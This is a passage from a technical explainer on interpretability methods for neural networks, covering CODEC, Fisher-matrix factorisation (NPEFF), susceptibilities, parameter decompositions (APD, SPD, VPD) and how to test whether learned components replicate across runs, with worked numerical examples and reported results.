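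The components of the contributions correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than those of the activations, especially in the middle layers. Computing contributions to each image's top logit may explain part of this difference. Two images with almost identical activations can have very different contributions if the network assigns them to different classes, because the gradients then come from different logits. The contributions therefore contain information about the predicted class before the SAE is trained on them. Computing every image's contributions to the same logit would show how much of the correlation remains.

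The ablation results are stronger evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the component whose scores correlated best with it and selected the channels with the largest loadings. They then removed either these channels or all the others. For black widow spiders, they used the two best components. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and largely spared the others, while keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, this took fewer channels than the same procedure with components of the activations. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

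CODEC's advantage over activations is clearer in ViT-B, a vision transformer, even though ablation worked less well there overall. In the residual stream, components of the activations correlated more strongly with classes than components of the contributions did. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the activation components harmed other classes more than the intended one. Ablating the contribution components had the intended effect, which mostly grew with depth. So a component can correlate strongly with a class without helping the network predict it.

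CODEC has not yet produced components for a language model. Melander and colleagues timed the first step on Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion weights, and found that Integrated Gradients took about eight seconds per 128-token input. They left the SAE for later work.

### Factorising Fisher matrices

CODEC examines one layer at a time and measures effects on one number. An early method, NPEFF, uses the weights of the whole network and all of its output probabilities. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, start from the *per-example Fisher matrix*:

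F(x) = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average is over the labels y, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If we change the weights by a small vector δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½δᵀF(x)δ. F(x) therefore shows which small changes to the weights would alter the prediction on x.

For example, suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are zero, so each label has a probability of one half. For the input (1, 0), the only nonzero entry of F is the one for w₁, which is ¼. Raising w₁ by 0.2 changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about ½ × ¼ × 0.2² = 0.005, and changing w₂ has no effect. For the input (0, 1), the weights swap roles. A set containing both kinds of input has two components, one for each weight.

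NPEFF looks for these components by approximating each input's matrix as a weighted sum of shared matrices:

Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Hⱼ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The method minimises the total squared error over all inputs. Wᵢⱼ is the score of component j on input i. In the low-rank version, each Hⱼ has the form gⱼgⱼᵀ, where gⱼ is a direction in the space of weights. The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which reduces the problem to ordinary nonnegative matrix factorisation but loses information about how weights act together. In the example, raising w₁ by 0.2 and lowering w₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output for the input (1, 1), but the diagonal approximation predicts a divergence of 0.01.

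A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so Matena and Raffel store only the largest values of the gradients or the matrix's diagonal. They scale every matrix to the same Frobenius norm because, without this scaling, a few unusual inputs dominated the components.

NPEFF was tested on ResNet-50 and on two versions of the language model BERT, one that judges whether two questions are duplicates and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Most components seemed to have a recognisable meaning. One BERT component scored highest on pairs of questions that differed only in a place name, and another on pairs of sentences where the second added a detail missing from the first. A component in ResNet-50 scored highest on images of striped animals.

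Because each component corresponds to a direction in weight space, Matena and Raffel could test it by changing the weights. In the low-rank version, they moved the weights by 0.1 along gⱼ, after removing its overlap with most other components. They then calculated the ratio of the change in predictions on the component's 128 highest-scoring inputs to the change on 10,000 random inputs. On the sentence task, the median ratio was 7.64 for low-rank components and 5.26 for diagonal ones. On ResNet-50, the diagonal version did better, with a median of 4.81 against 2.45 for the low-rank version.

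Some inputs are sensitive to any change in the weights, which could produce high ratios by itself. Matena and Raffel checked this by comparing the sizes of the original Fisher matrices, which generally differed too little to explain the ratios. They also used inputs that had played no part in the factorisation. However, they tried both directions along gⱼ and reported the larger ratio, which inflates the results somewhat. The test shows that the components predict the effects of real weight changes, but a direction can pass it without corresponding to one meaningful step of the computation.

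A model with a known algorithm gives some evidence on that question. Matena and Raffel built one for a simplified version of the sentence task using TRACR, which compiles a program into transformer weights. When they used 32 components, the 128 highest-scoring inputs for 30 of them all shared at least one concept from the program. When they used 128 components, this was true of 92. They also tried to repair the BERT model by altering 48 components that seemed to reflect faulty reasoning, but only four changes raised accuracy by at least half a percent.

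More recent work supports the link between Fisher matrices and interventions, with qualifications. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. *Attention heads* are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. From one training checkpoint to the next, changes in the sum of a head's or MLP's diagonal Fisher entries had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the sum is less informative about what any single head does.

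### Susceptibilities

Another way to study a network's parts is to ask how they would respond to slightly different training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure this response without retraining the network. They consider a probability distribution over weight settings w near the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

L is the loss on the original data, nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss, and γ sets how closely it stays to the trained weights. For an attention head C, let φ_C be the increase in loss when only that head's weights change. The analyst then imagines replacing a small fraction h of the data with other data, such as legal text. The head's *susceptibility* is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues prove that

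χ = −Cov[φ_C, ΔL]

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance uses weight settings drawn for the original data, so one set of samples serves for many different shifts. To draw them, Baker and colleagues repeatedly take small training steps with added random noise.

The new data can also be a single token in a particular context. Suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on a closing bracket by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on top of that. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the head harms the prediction of this bracket more than other predictions, which suggests that the head supports predicting the bracket. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses the token. These interpretations apply after subtracting each head's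 average.

In the resulting table, each row is a token in its context, or a whole data set, and each column is a head. Baker and colleagues built such a table for a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, including computer code, patents and court opinions, and applied PCA to each layer separately.

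| Component | Variance explained, first and second layer | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34%, 99.14% | Word endings and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads, about equally |
| 2 | 1.83%, 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | Induction heads and their partners against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73%, 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, three of them known to match brackets |

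Induction heads continue repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". Earlier work on the same model identified five heads involved in this, and the second component separated exactly these five from the others. The same separation appeared in three more models trained from different seeds. The component accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so an analyst who kept only enough components to explain 95% would have missed it.

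For two heads on two text collections, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with how much ablating the head changed each token's loss. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that ablation does not confirm the individual values, although noise alone would be unlikely to recover the induction heads in four models.

Later studies kept the table but replaced PCA. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the same small model through training using UMAP, which draws a map that keeps similar rows close together. A group of space and newline tokens separated from the rest, which Wang, Baker and colleagues interpret as evidence of a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) removed the dominant first component and grouped 780,000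 tokens from Pythia-14M into 510 clusters. An opening bracket after a function name fell into a different cluster from one that introduces a multiple-choice answer. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from an SAE, although that SAE came from the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but clustering tokens directly in those models gave only 241 to 358 clusters.

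Researchers have since applied susceptibilities to larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates them for a version of Gemma 2 9B that scores the quality of answers. Estimating them is expensive because every head needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues paid about $5,000 to cover one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B.

Sampling may be a more serious obstacle. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of sampler on Pythia-1B to estimate a related quantity. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When they restricted the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the samples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the separate concern that a susceptibility describes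 an average over sampled weights, not what happens when training continues on the new data.

### The choice of output

The results of all three methods depend on how the analyst measures the output. For example, a neuron that adds 1 to every logit contributes 1 to the top logit but nothing to the difference between two logits, and it does not change the predicted probabilities. Melander and colleagues also tried a target that contrasts outputs. The contributions were about as sparse as before, but the components may still differ.

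NPEFF avoids this problem by using the probabilities. In the two-label example, the Fisher matrix is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. But scaling all the matrices to the same size removes this difference, so a component can have a high score on an input where changing its weights would barely affect the prediction.

Susceptibilities depend on the loss over general text. A head that matters only for a rare kind of text hardly changes this loss, so sampling noise can easily swamp its susceptibilities.

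### Parts that back each other up

Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Either neuron alone is enough to keep the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

| Measurement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output after removing this neuron alone | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ |

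First-order estimates, which rely on the gradient at the current weights and activations, miss both neurons. The Fisher matrix is also zero for their weights, so NPEFF would find no component here. Susceptibilities similarly miss heads with good backups, because φ_C changes one head while the others stay fixed, and such a head can change a great deal without raising the loss. Integrated Gradients gives each neuron half of the credit, but this does not predict the effect of removing either one.

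Real networks contain such backups. In ViT-B, removing all the attention heads or the entire MLP from one block typically lowered performance by only about 10%. Language models have backup heads that take over when another head fails, so Ji and colleagues ablated parts together as well as singly. They found that the Fisher entries linking two parts, along with higher-order terms, tracked how far the effect of removing both differed from the sum of the separate effects. The diagonal version of NPEFF discards those Fisher entries. Decompositions trained by ablation address the problem more directly by removing many parts at once during training.

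## Splitting weights into parts that account for the output

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Many splits have the same total, so the method uses the network's outputs to help choose one where the network needs only a few components to produce its output on any one input.

For example, the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon multiplies its input by a 2 × 5 matrix W, whose columns are the five corners of the pentagon. An SVD splits W into two components, and the network needs both for most inputs. We could instead split W into five components, each keeping one column and setting the other four to zero. If only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's component, because the other four multiply zeros. An SVD cannot find this split, for the same reason that PCA cannot undo superposition.

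Largely the same researchers developed three methods for finding such splits, and the results below are their own. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which replaces APD's gradient estimates with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

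| Method | Date | What a component is | How the method finds the components an input needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | January 2025 | A full set of weights for the whole network | Gradients, keeping a fixed number |
| SPD | June 2025 | A rank-one part of one weight matrix | Learned causal importance, tested by random ablations |
| VPD | April 2026 | A rank-one part of one weight matrix | Learned causal importance, tested by random and worst-case ablations |

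### Attribution-based decomposition

APD trains its components with three losses. The first is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input. It keeps the components with the largest estimated contributions, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third loss penalises the singular values of each component's matrices, which favours simple components that have low rank and span few layers.

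This design has three weaknesses. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst must also choose the number of components in advance, and the results are very sensitive to this choice. Finally, gradients can poorly estimate the effect of removing a component, for example when one neuron compensates for the loss of another.

### Causal importance

SPD reduces memory use by splitting each weight matrix separately into weight components of the form uvᵀ. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but storing one component takes only 2,000 numbers. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, as in the pentagon example.

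Instead of keeping a fixed number of components, SPD learns a causal importance g for each component on each input. During training, it multiplies the component by a random number m, called a mask, drawn uniformly between g and 1:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can lose any amount. One loss penalises differences between the masked network's output and the original output, and another penalises high importances. An importance therefore stays high only if ablating the component would harm the output. In SPD, a very small neural network predicts each component's importance from v·h, which measures how strongly the component reads the layer's input h.

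Removing a component with high importance may not change the output. In the earlier example, the output is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both activations equal 1. If each neuron's outgoing weight is one component, and the first has an importance of 1 and the second has 0, every permitted mask leaves the output at 1. The same is true if the importances are swapped. SPD can therefore detect that the network needs one of the two components, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network may still compute its output without a causally important component, because other parts can compensate.

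### Recovering known mechanisms

Both methods found the five single-column components of the pentagon network, and both worked on a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions. The papers compare the recovered columns with the true ones in direction and length. For each column of W, they find the component whose corresponding column has the highest cosine similarity with it. The average of these similarities is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which is 1 when every direction is correct. To compare lengths, they divide the length of each recovered column by the length of the true one.

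| Network | MMCS, APD | MMCS, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

APD's components are 6% to 11% too short, probably because its simplicity loss penalises the size of the weights. SPD penalises only the importances, so its penalty does not shrink the weights.

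Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into the middle of both networks. In the smaller one, where APD failed, SPD found the same five components for W and two for the identity matrix. Those two were needed on almost every input. They only have to add up to the identity matrix, and many other pairs would do so too, so an analyst should interpret their sum instead of looking for a separate meaning in each.

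A harder test used a network with 50 hidden neurons that learns to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. There are more functions than neurons, so each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. APD found a component for each function. Braun and colleagues checked the components by ablating half of them at a time. The error rose only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, but rose a lot when the ablated half included them. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

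SPD also found 100 components in the weights leading into the hidden neurons, one for each function. But for the weights leading out, it found 50 components that were all active together, whereas APD had found about one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD's answer is correct and that APD kept the wrong number of components. They had not been sure beforehand what the right answer was for these weights, so this part of the result does not show that SPD recovered a known mechanism.

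SPD also decomposed a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions, which is deeper than APD could decompose. However, the results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random seed and required a suitable penalty on the importances. In the one-layer network, a low penalty left several components active for each function, while a high penalty pushed the importances well below 1 and harmed reconstruction. Choosing the penalty is easier when researchers know roughly what the components should look like.

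### Why any combination is a stricter test

SPD could have used the importances directly as masks, removing all unneeded components completely and at the same time. To see what this would miss, take the earlier pair of components that contribute 5u and −5u, call them A and B, and suppose that later layers respond to u.

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
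| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5u |
| 1 | 0 | 5u |
| ½ | 1 | −2.5u |

Removing both has no effect, so a test that removes all the unneeded components together would allow both to have an importance of 0. If the output must stay the same under every combination of ablations, they can't both be 0, as the last three rows show. If only A had an importance of 1, ablating B would still leave 5u, so both components must have an importance of 1.

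Bushnaq and colleagues show that a decomposition can pass the weaker test without explaining anything. For each training input, we could invent a component that produces the right output by itself, and give it an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. We could then add one last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, so that the components sum to the original weights. On each training input, removing all the unneeded components leaves a single component that produces exactly the right output. But the components are just a lookup table of the training data. This decomposition fails the stricter test because restoring some of the unneeded components would ruin the output.

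The stricter test also lets analysts combine explanations. If components A and B are enough for one input, and C and D are enough for another, a network containing all four should give the right output on both. Under the weaker test, C and D might interfere with the output on the first input.

### VPD's five losses

Random masks can miss harmful combinations. Suppose 1,000 components count as unneeded on some input, and half add 0.01 to a logit while the rest subtract 0.01. With random masks, their total effect is typically about 0.09, but keeping only the positive half adds 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also trains on masks chosen to increase the error.

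| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Differences from the original output under the most harmful masks the method can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Differences from the original output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all components, averaged over text positions |
| Frequency minimality | The importance of components that many positions need |
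| Weight difference | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components |

VPD searches for harmful masks by taking gradient steps that increase the reconstruction error, while keeping each mask between its component's importance and 1. An unrestricted search would be too strict, because inactive features in a network with superposition leave small amounts of interference, like the contributions of 0.01 above. These normally cancel, and an analyst would not want to count every one as important. VPD therefore limits how closely the search can fit one text. During training, the search on each batch of texts starts from the result of the previous batch and takes only three steps.

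The exponent p in the third loss falls from 2 to 0.4 over training. At low values of p, the loss approximately counts the components with nonzero importance, which favours having only a few active at each position.

The fourth loss, the frequency loss, discourages components from combining two unrelated jobs. In some earlier decompositions, one component seemed to do one job when v·h was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance loss doesn't favor separating the jobs, because one component needed at 500 positions adds as much to it as two needed at 250 each. The frequency loss multiplies each component's total importance n by log₂(1 + n). Before averaging over positions, this gives 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484 for the single component and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251 ≈ 3,986 for the pair, so splitting the component lowers the frequency loss by about 11%.

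The last loss is needed because the components may not add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD puts the difference into a remainder for each matrix and fixes the remainder's importance at 0. Both kinds of mask can ablate the remainder, which makes useful computation less likely to end up there, and the last loss keeps the remainder small.

VPD also replaces SPD's many tiny importance networks with a single transformer. This transformer takes in activations from every layer and every position, including later positions that the language model itself cannot use. The dimensions in the paper imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model that VPD decomposed. A network this large could do much of the language model's computation itself if its predicted importances were used directly as masks. They set only the lower limit of each mask, which gives the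 network much less opportunity to do so.

### A small language model in 38,912 components

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components but left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to logits. Only 9,972 components remained alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 were active at each position, or about nine per matrix.

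| Layer | Live components | Active per position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

How well the components reproduce the model depends on which ones are used. The last column below shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss as those components.

| Components in use | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
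|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the components add up to almost the original weights, but any exact split would do at least as well. The loss of 2.94 in the fourth row is more informative because it comes from only the 205 active components. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training. Components that VPD marks as unneeded therefore still help with prediction.

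Bushnaq and colleagues consider these figures better than the 10% from the SAE test on GPT-4. That test replaced the activations of only one layer, while VPD replaced 24 matrices at once. But the models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally well.

Some mechanisms need several components, as the identity matrix did. After the decomposition, VPD groups components that tend to be important at the same positions. This can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key weights of an induction head. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because most single components already seemed to have a clear meaning.

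A component can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, VPD found a query component and a key component that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. An analyst studying one head at a time might look for this mechanism in a single head, which gives most of its attention to the previous token. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query components in the layer had little effect.

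### Worst-case ablations

For evaluation, VPD starts a new search for harmful masks on each batch and makes the same choices for every text in the batch. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, ablating only supposedly unneeded components therefore makes the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. Interference specific to one text is unlikely to explain all of this, because the search has to damage predictions on 128 texts with the same choices.

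Bushnaq and colleagues expect that decompositions can be made much more robust to ablation, though they do not think one should withstand every possible ablation. They suggest judging robustness by the ablations someone would actually want to make. The loss of 2.84 under random masks suggests that most combinations of ablations do limited damage. But an analyst who removes a chosen set of components should check the result directly, since the importances do not guarantee that removing them is safe.

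The difference between the two kinds of test also matters when explaining a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that produces this prediction, training new importances for this text alone. Using the importances directly as masks, they found 14 components that predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely once harmful masks partly restored the others. Training with harmful masks gave a set of 158 components.

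They then ablated the components that write the output of the second layer's attention at the last position. In the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the set of 158, it fell to 0.021 under harmful masks but stayed close to 1 with the importances as masks. An analyst using the second, easier test would have concluded that these components do not matter here.

The 158 components are still not a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each component influences the next, and connected the components in a graph based on these estimates. The graph does not describe the function that turns one component's activity into another's, so nobody could compute the model's output from it. VPD splits the weight matrices but does not explain how the components interact in the nonlinear steps between those matrices.

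### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model, one with separate features for each MLP and one with features that write to several layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either transcoder, whether they measured sparsity by counting the active components in each matrix, the active components behind each MLP's output, or all the weights in the active components.

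This comparison favours VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. But only the transcoders overfitted to their training objective. The evidence that VPD is stable across evaluations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is generally sparser.

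VPD's components are not clearly easier to interpret, either. In an intruder test judged by a language model, they scored about as well as those of transcoders trained on activations, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. VPD's score depended on ignoring importances below 0.1. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since it raised the validation loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

### More capacity without more components

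A larger transcoder or SAE often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. The number of features then depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the structure of the network. VPD should resist this because of its masks. If it replaced a component with two copies, each marked as important on half of the inputs, each copy would have to make the component's full contribution on its half. Whenever a mask restored the other copy, the contribution would double and the output would change.

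Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of components, from 19,456 to 155,648. In each run, between 6,500 and 7,000 components were active at least once in a million tokens. (The earlier figure of 9,972 uses a different definition of a live component.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

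Because of this result, an analyst who provides enough capacity doesn't need to worry much about the exact amount. But a constant number of components doesn't show that they are correct, or that two runs find the same ones.

### Editing a component by hand

If a component does only one job, changing its weights should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They chose a component in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but has little or no activity on other colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had the intended effect but also changed some other predictions.

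For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same MLP matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. The training rewarded predicting "o" after the first character and penalised changes to the surrounding predictions. They compared how much each method changed other predictions for a given probability of "o".

| Adapter's training examples | Fewer side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Fewer side effects in other text |
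|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter | Manual edit |
| 947 | Adapter | Adapter |

The manual edit may therefore be useful when there are few labelled examples. In this experiment, however, the adapters also depended on VPD, because their training examples came from places where the chosen component was causally important. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, since they chose it after finding a few components that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

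## Testing whether components replicate

Although the number of VPD components is stable, two runs may not find the same ones. To check, the analyst has to repeat the decomposition and compare the components. The meaning of a match or mismatch depends on what changed between the runs.

### Four ways to repeat a decomposition

| What changes | What should agree | What need not agree |
|---|---|---|
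| The seed of the decomposition | Directions or weight components, scores, and effects on the output | The order of the components |
| The data used for fitting | The same, once both decompositions run on a common set of inputs | How much variation each component explains |
| The network, through retraining | Outputs, and also scores and effects if both networks compute the answer in the same way | Directions, neuron loadings and raw weights |
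| The architecture | The same as after retraining, on matched inputs or text positions | Directions, and the layer where a component appears |

Rerunning the decomposition with a new seed or new data leaves the network unchanged, so a direction in its activations means the same thing in both runs. If the network is retrained, neuron 12 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other. Two networks can also give the same outputs with hidden activations of different sizes, like the two earlier networks that both compute 6x. To match components between retrained networks, the analyst has to compare the components' scores on the same inputs or their effects on the output.

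If rerunning the decomposition on the same network with a new seed changes the components, the method and its assumptions do not determine a unique decomposition. If the components stay the same across seeds but change when someone retrains the network, the two networks may work differently.

PCA and CCA make no random choices, so they pass the seed test automatically. PCA would return the same mixtures of "cat" and "car" every time, so agreement between runs does not show that components are correct.

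### Joint fits and separate fits

A crosscoder computes one score per feature and uses it for both models, so the scores cannot differ between the models. A feature that reconstructs both models equally well therefore does not by itself show that a finding replicated in the second model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) makes this point about another group's SAE, which was trained on several vision models at once and has a shared code that aligns the models' concepts "by construction".

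*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of several language models into a common space and trains one SAE on the mapped activations of four of them. On the same input, two models typically share about 24 of their 32 active features. OLMo, a fifth model that was not used to train the SAE, overlapped with the others just as much. But the mapping already aligns the models, so the overlap may show how well the mapping works rather than what a separate analysis of OLMo would have found.

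Two separately fitted dictionaries can disagree, so a match between them is evidence that their features replicate. When Ognev and colleagues matched separate SAEs after training, the correlation between models was only about 0.44, compared with 0.79 for SharedSAE. Only the lower figure tests replication, because those SAEs were fitted separately. To test whether a crosscoder's results replicate, an analyst can train a second crosscoder with another seed, or on another pair of models, and match its features to those of the first.

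### Matching two sets of components

Suppose two runs each produce a list of components, each represented by a direction of length one. The analyst computes the cosine between every direction in run A and every direction in run B, then pairs the components in one of two ways. *Best-cosine matching* pairs each component with its closest counterpart, even if several components share the same one. The average of these best cosines is the MMCS, which earlier measured how well APD and SPD recovered known components. *One-to-one matching* gives each component its own partner and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently.

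The two methods differ when one run contains near-duplicates, such as A1 and A2 here:

| Cosine | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Matching each run A component to the run B component with the highest cosine pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, which gives an MMCS of 0.925. Matching from run B to run A gives best cosines of 0.95 and 0.20, for an MMCS of 0.575. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and the average cosine is also 0.575.

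On real SAEs, the choice of matching method usually matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matching features either way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the two methods match almost identical sets of features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. But if both runs contain the same direction many times, even one-to-one matching counts it many times, so it is worth removing near-duplicates first.

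The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46°. At that angle, only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They match encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The two tests can give very different results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test.

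Matches also need a chance baseline, because the best of many random cosines can be fairly high. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, but the best match among 16,384 random directions averages about 0.14. With 512 directions in 128 dimensions, the best match averages about 0.27. Trained directions are not spread evenly, so a better baseline comes from the same kind of decomposition before training, or after training on random data with the same covariance as the activations.

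The runs must also start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed helped an earlier study match features between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues use more than two runs to estimate a *reappearance probability* for each feature. They train N + 1 SAEs with different seeds, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other N contain a match for each of its features. If a feature has a match in 71 of 95 other runs, its estimated probability is 71/95 ≈ 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.04. Two runs are enough to estimate the average probability over all features, but too few to estimate it well for any single feature. Even with nine runs, a feature with a true probability of 0.3 has a 6% chance of having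 no match in the other eight.

### Same subspace, different components

Two runs can agree completely about a subspace and still have no matching components. Suppose run A finds four perpendicular directions, A1 = (1, 0, 0, 0) to A4 = (0, 0, 0, 1), and run B finds four others in the same four-dimensional space:

| Cosine | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
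| B2 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B3 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B4 = ½(1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every cosine is 0.5 or −0.5, so no component reaches the threshold of 0.7, and the MMCS is 0.5. Yet A1 = ½(B1 + B2 + B3 + B4), and similar sums give A2, A3 and A4. To detect this, the analyst can compute the singular values of the table of cosines, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, as in CCA. Here all four equal 1, so the subspaces are identical. The analyst can also add up the squared cosines in each column. Here each sum is 1, so each of A's directions lies entirely within B's subspace. For two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the sum would average 4/768, or about 0.005.

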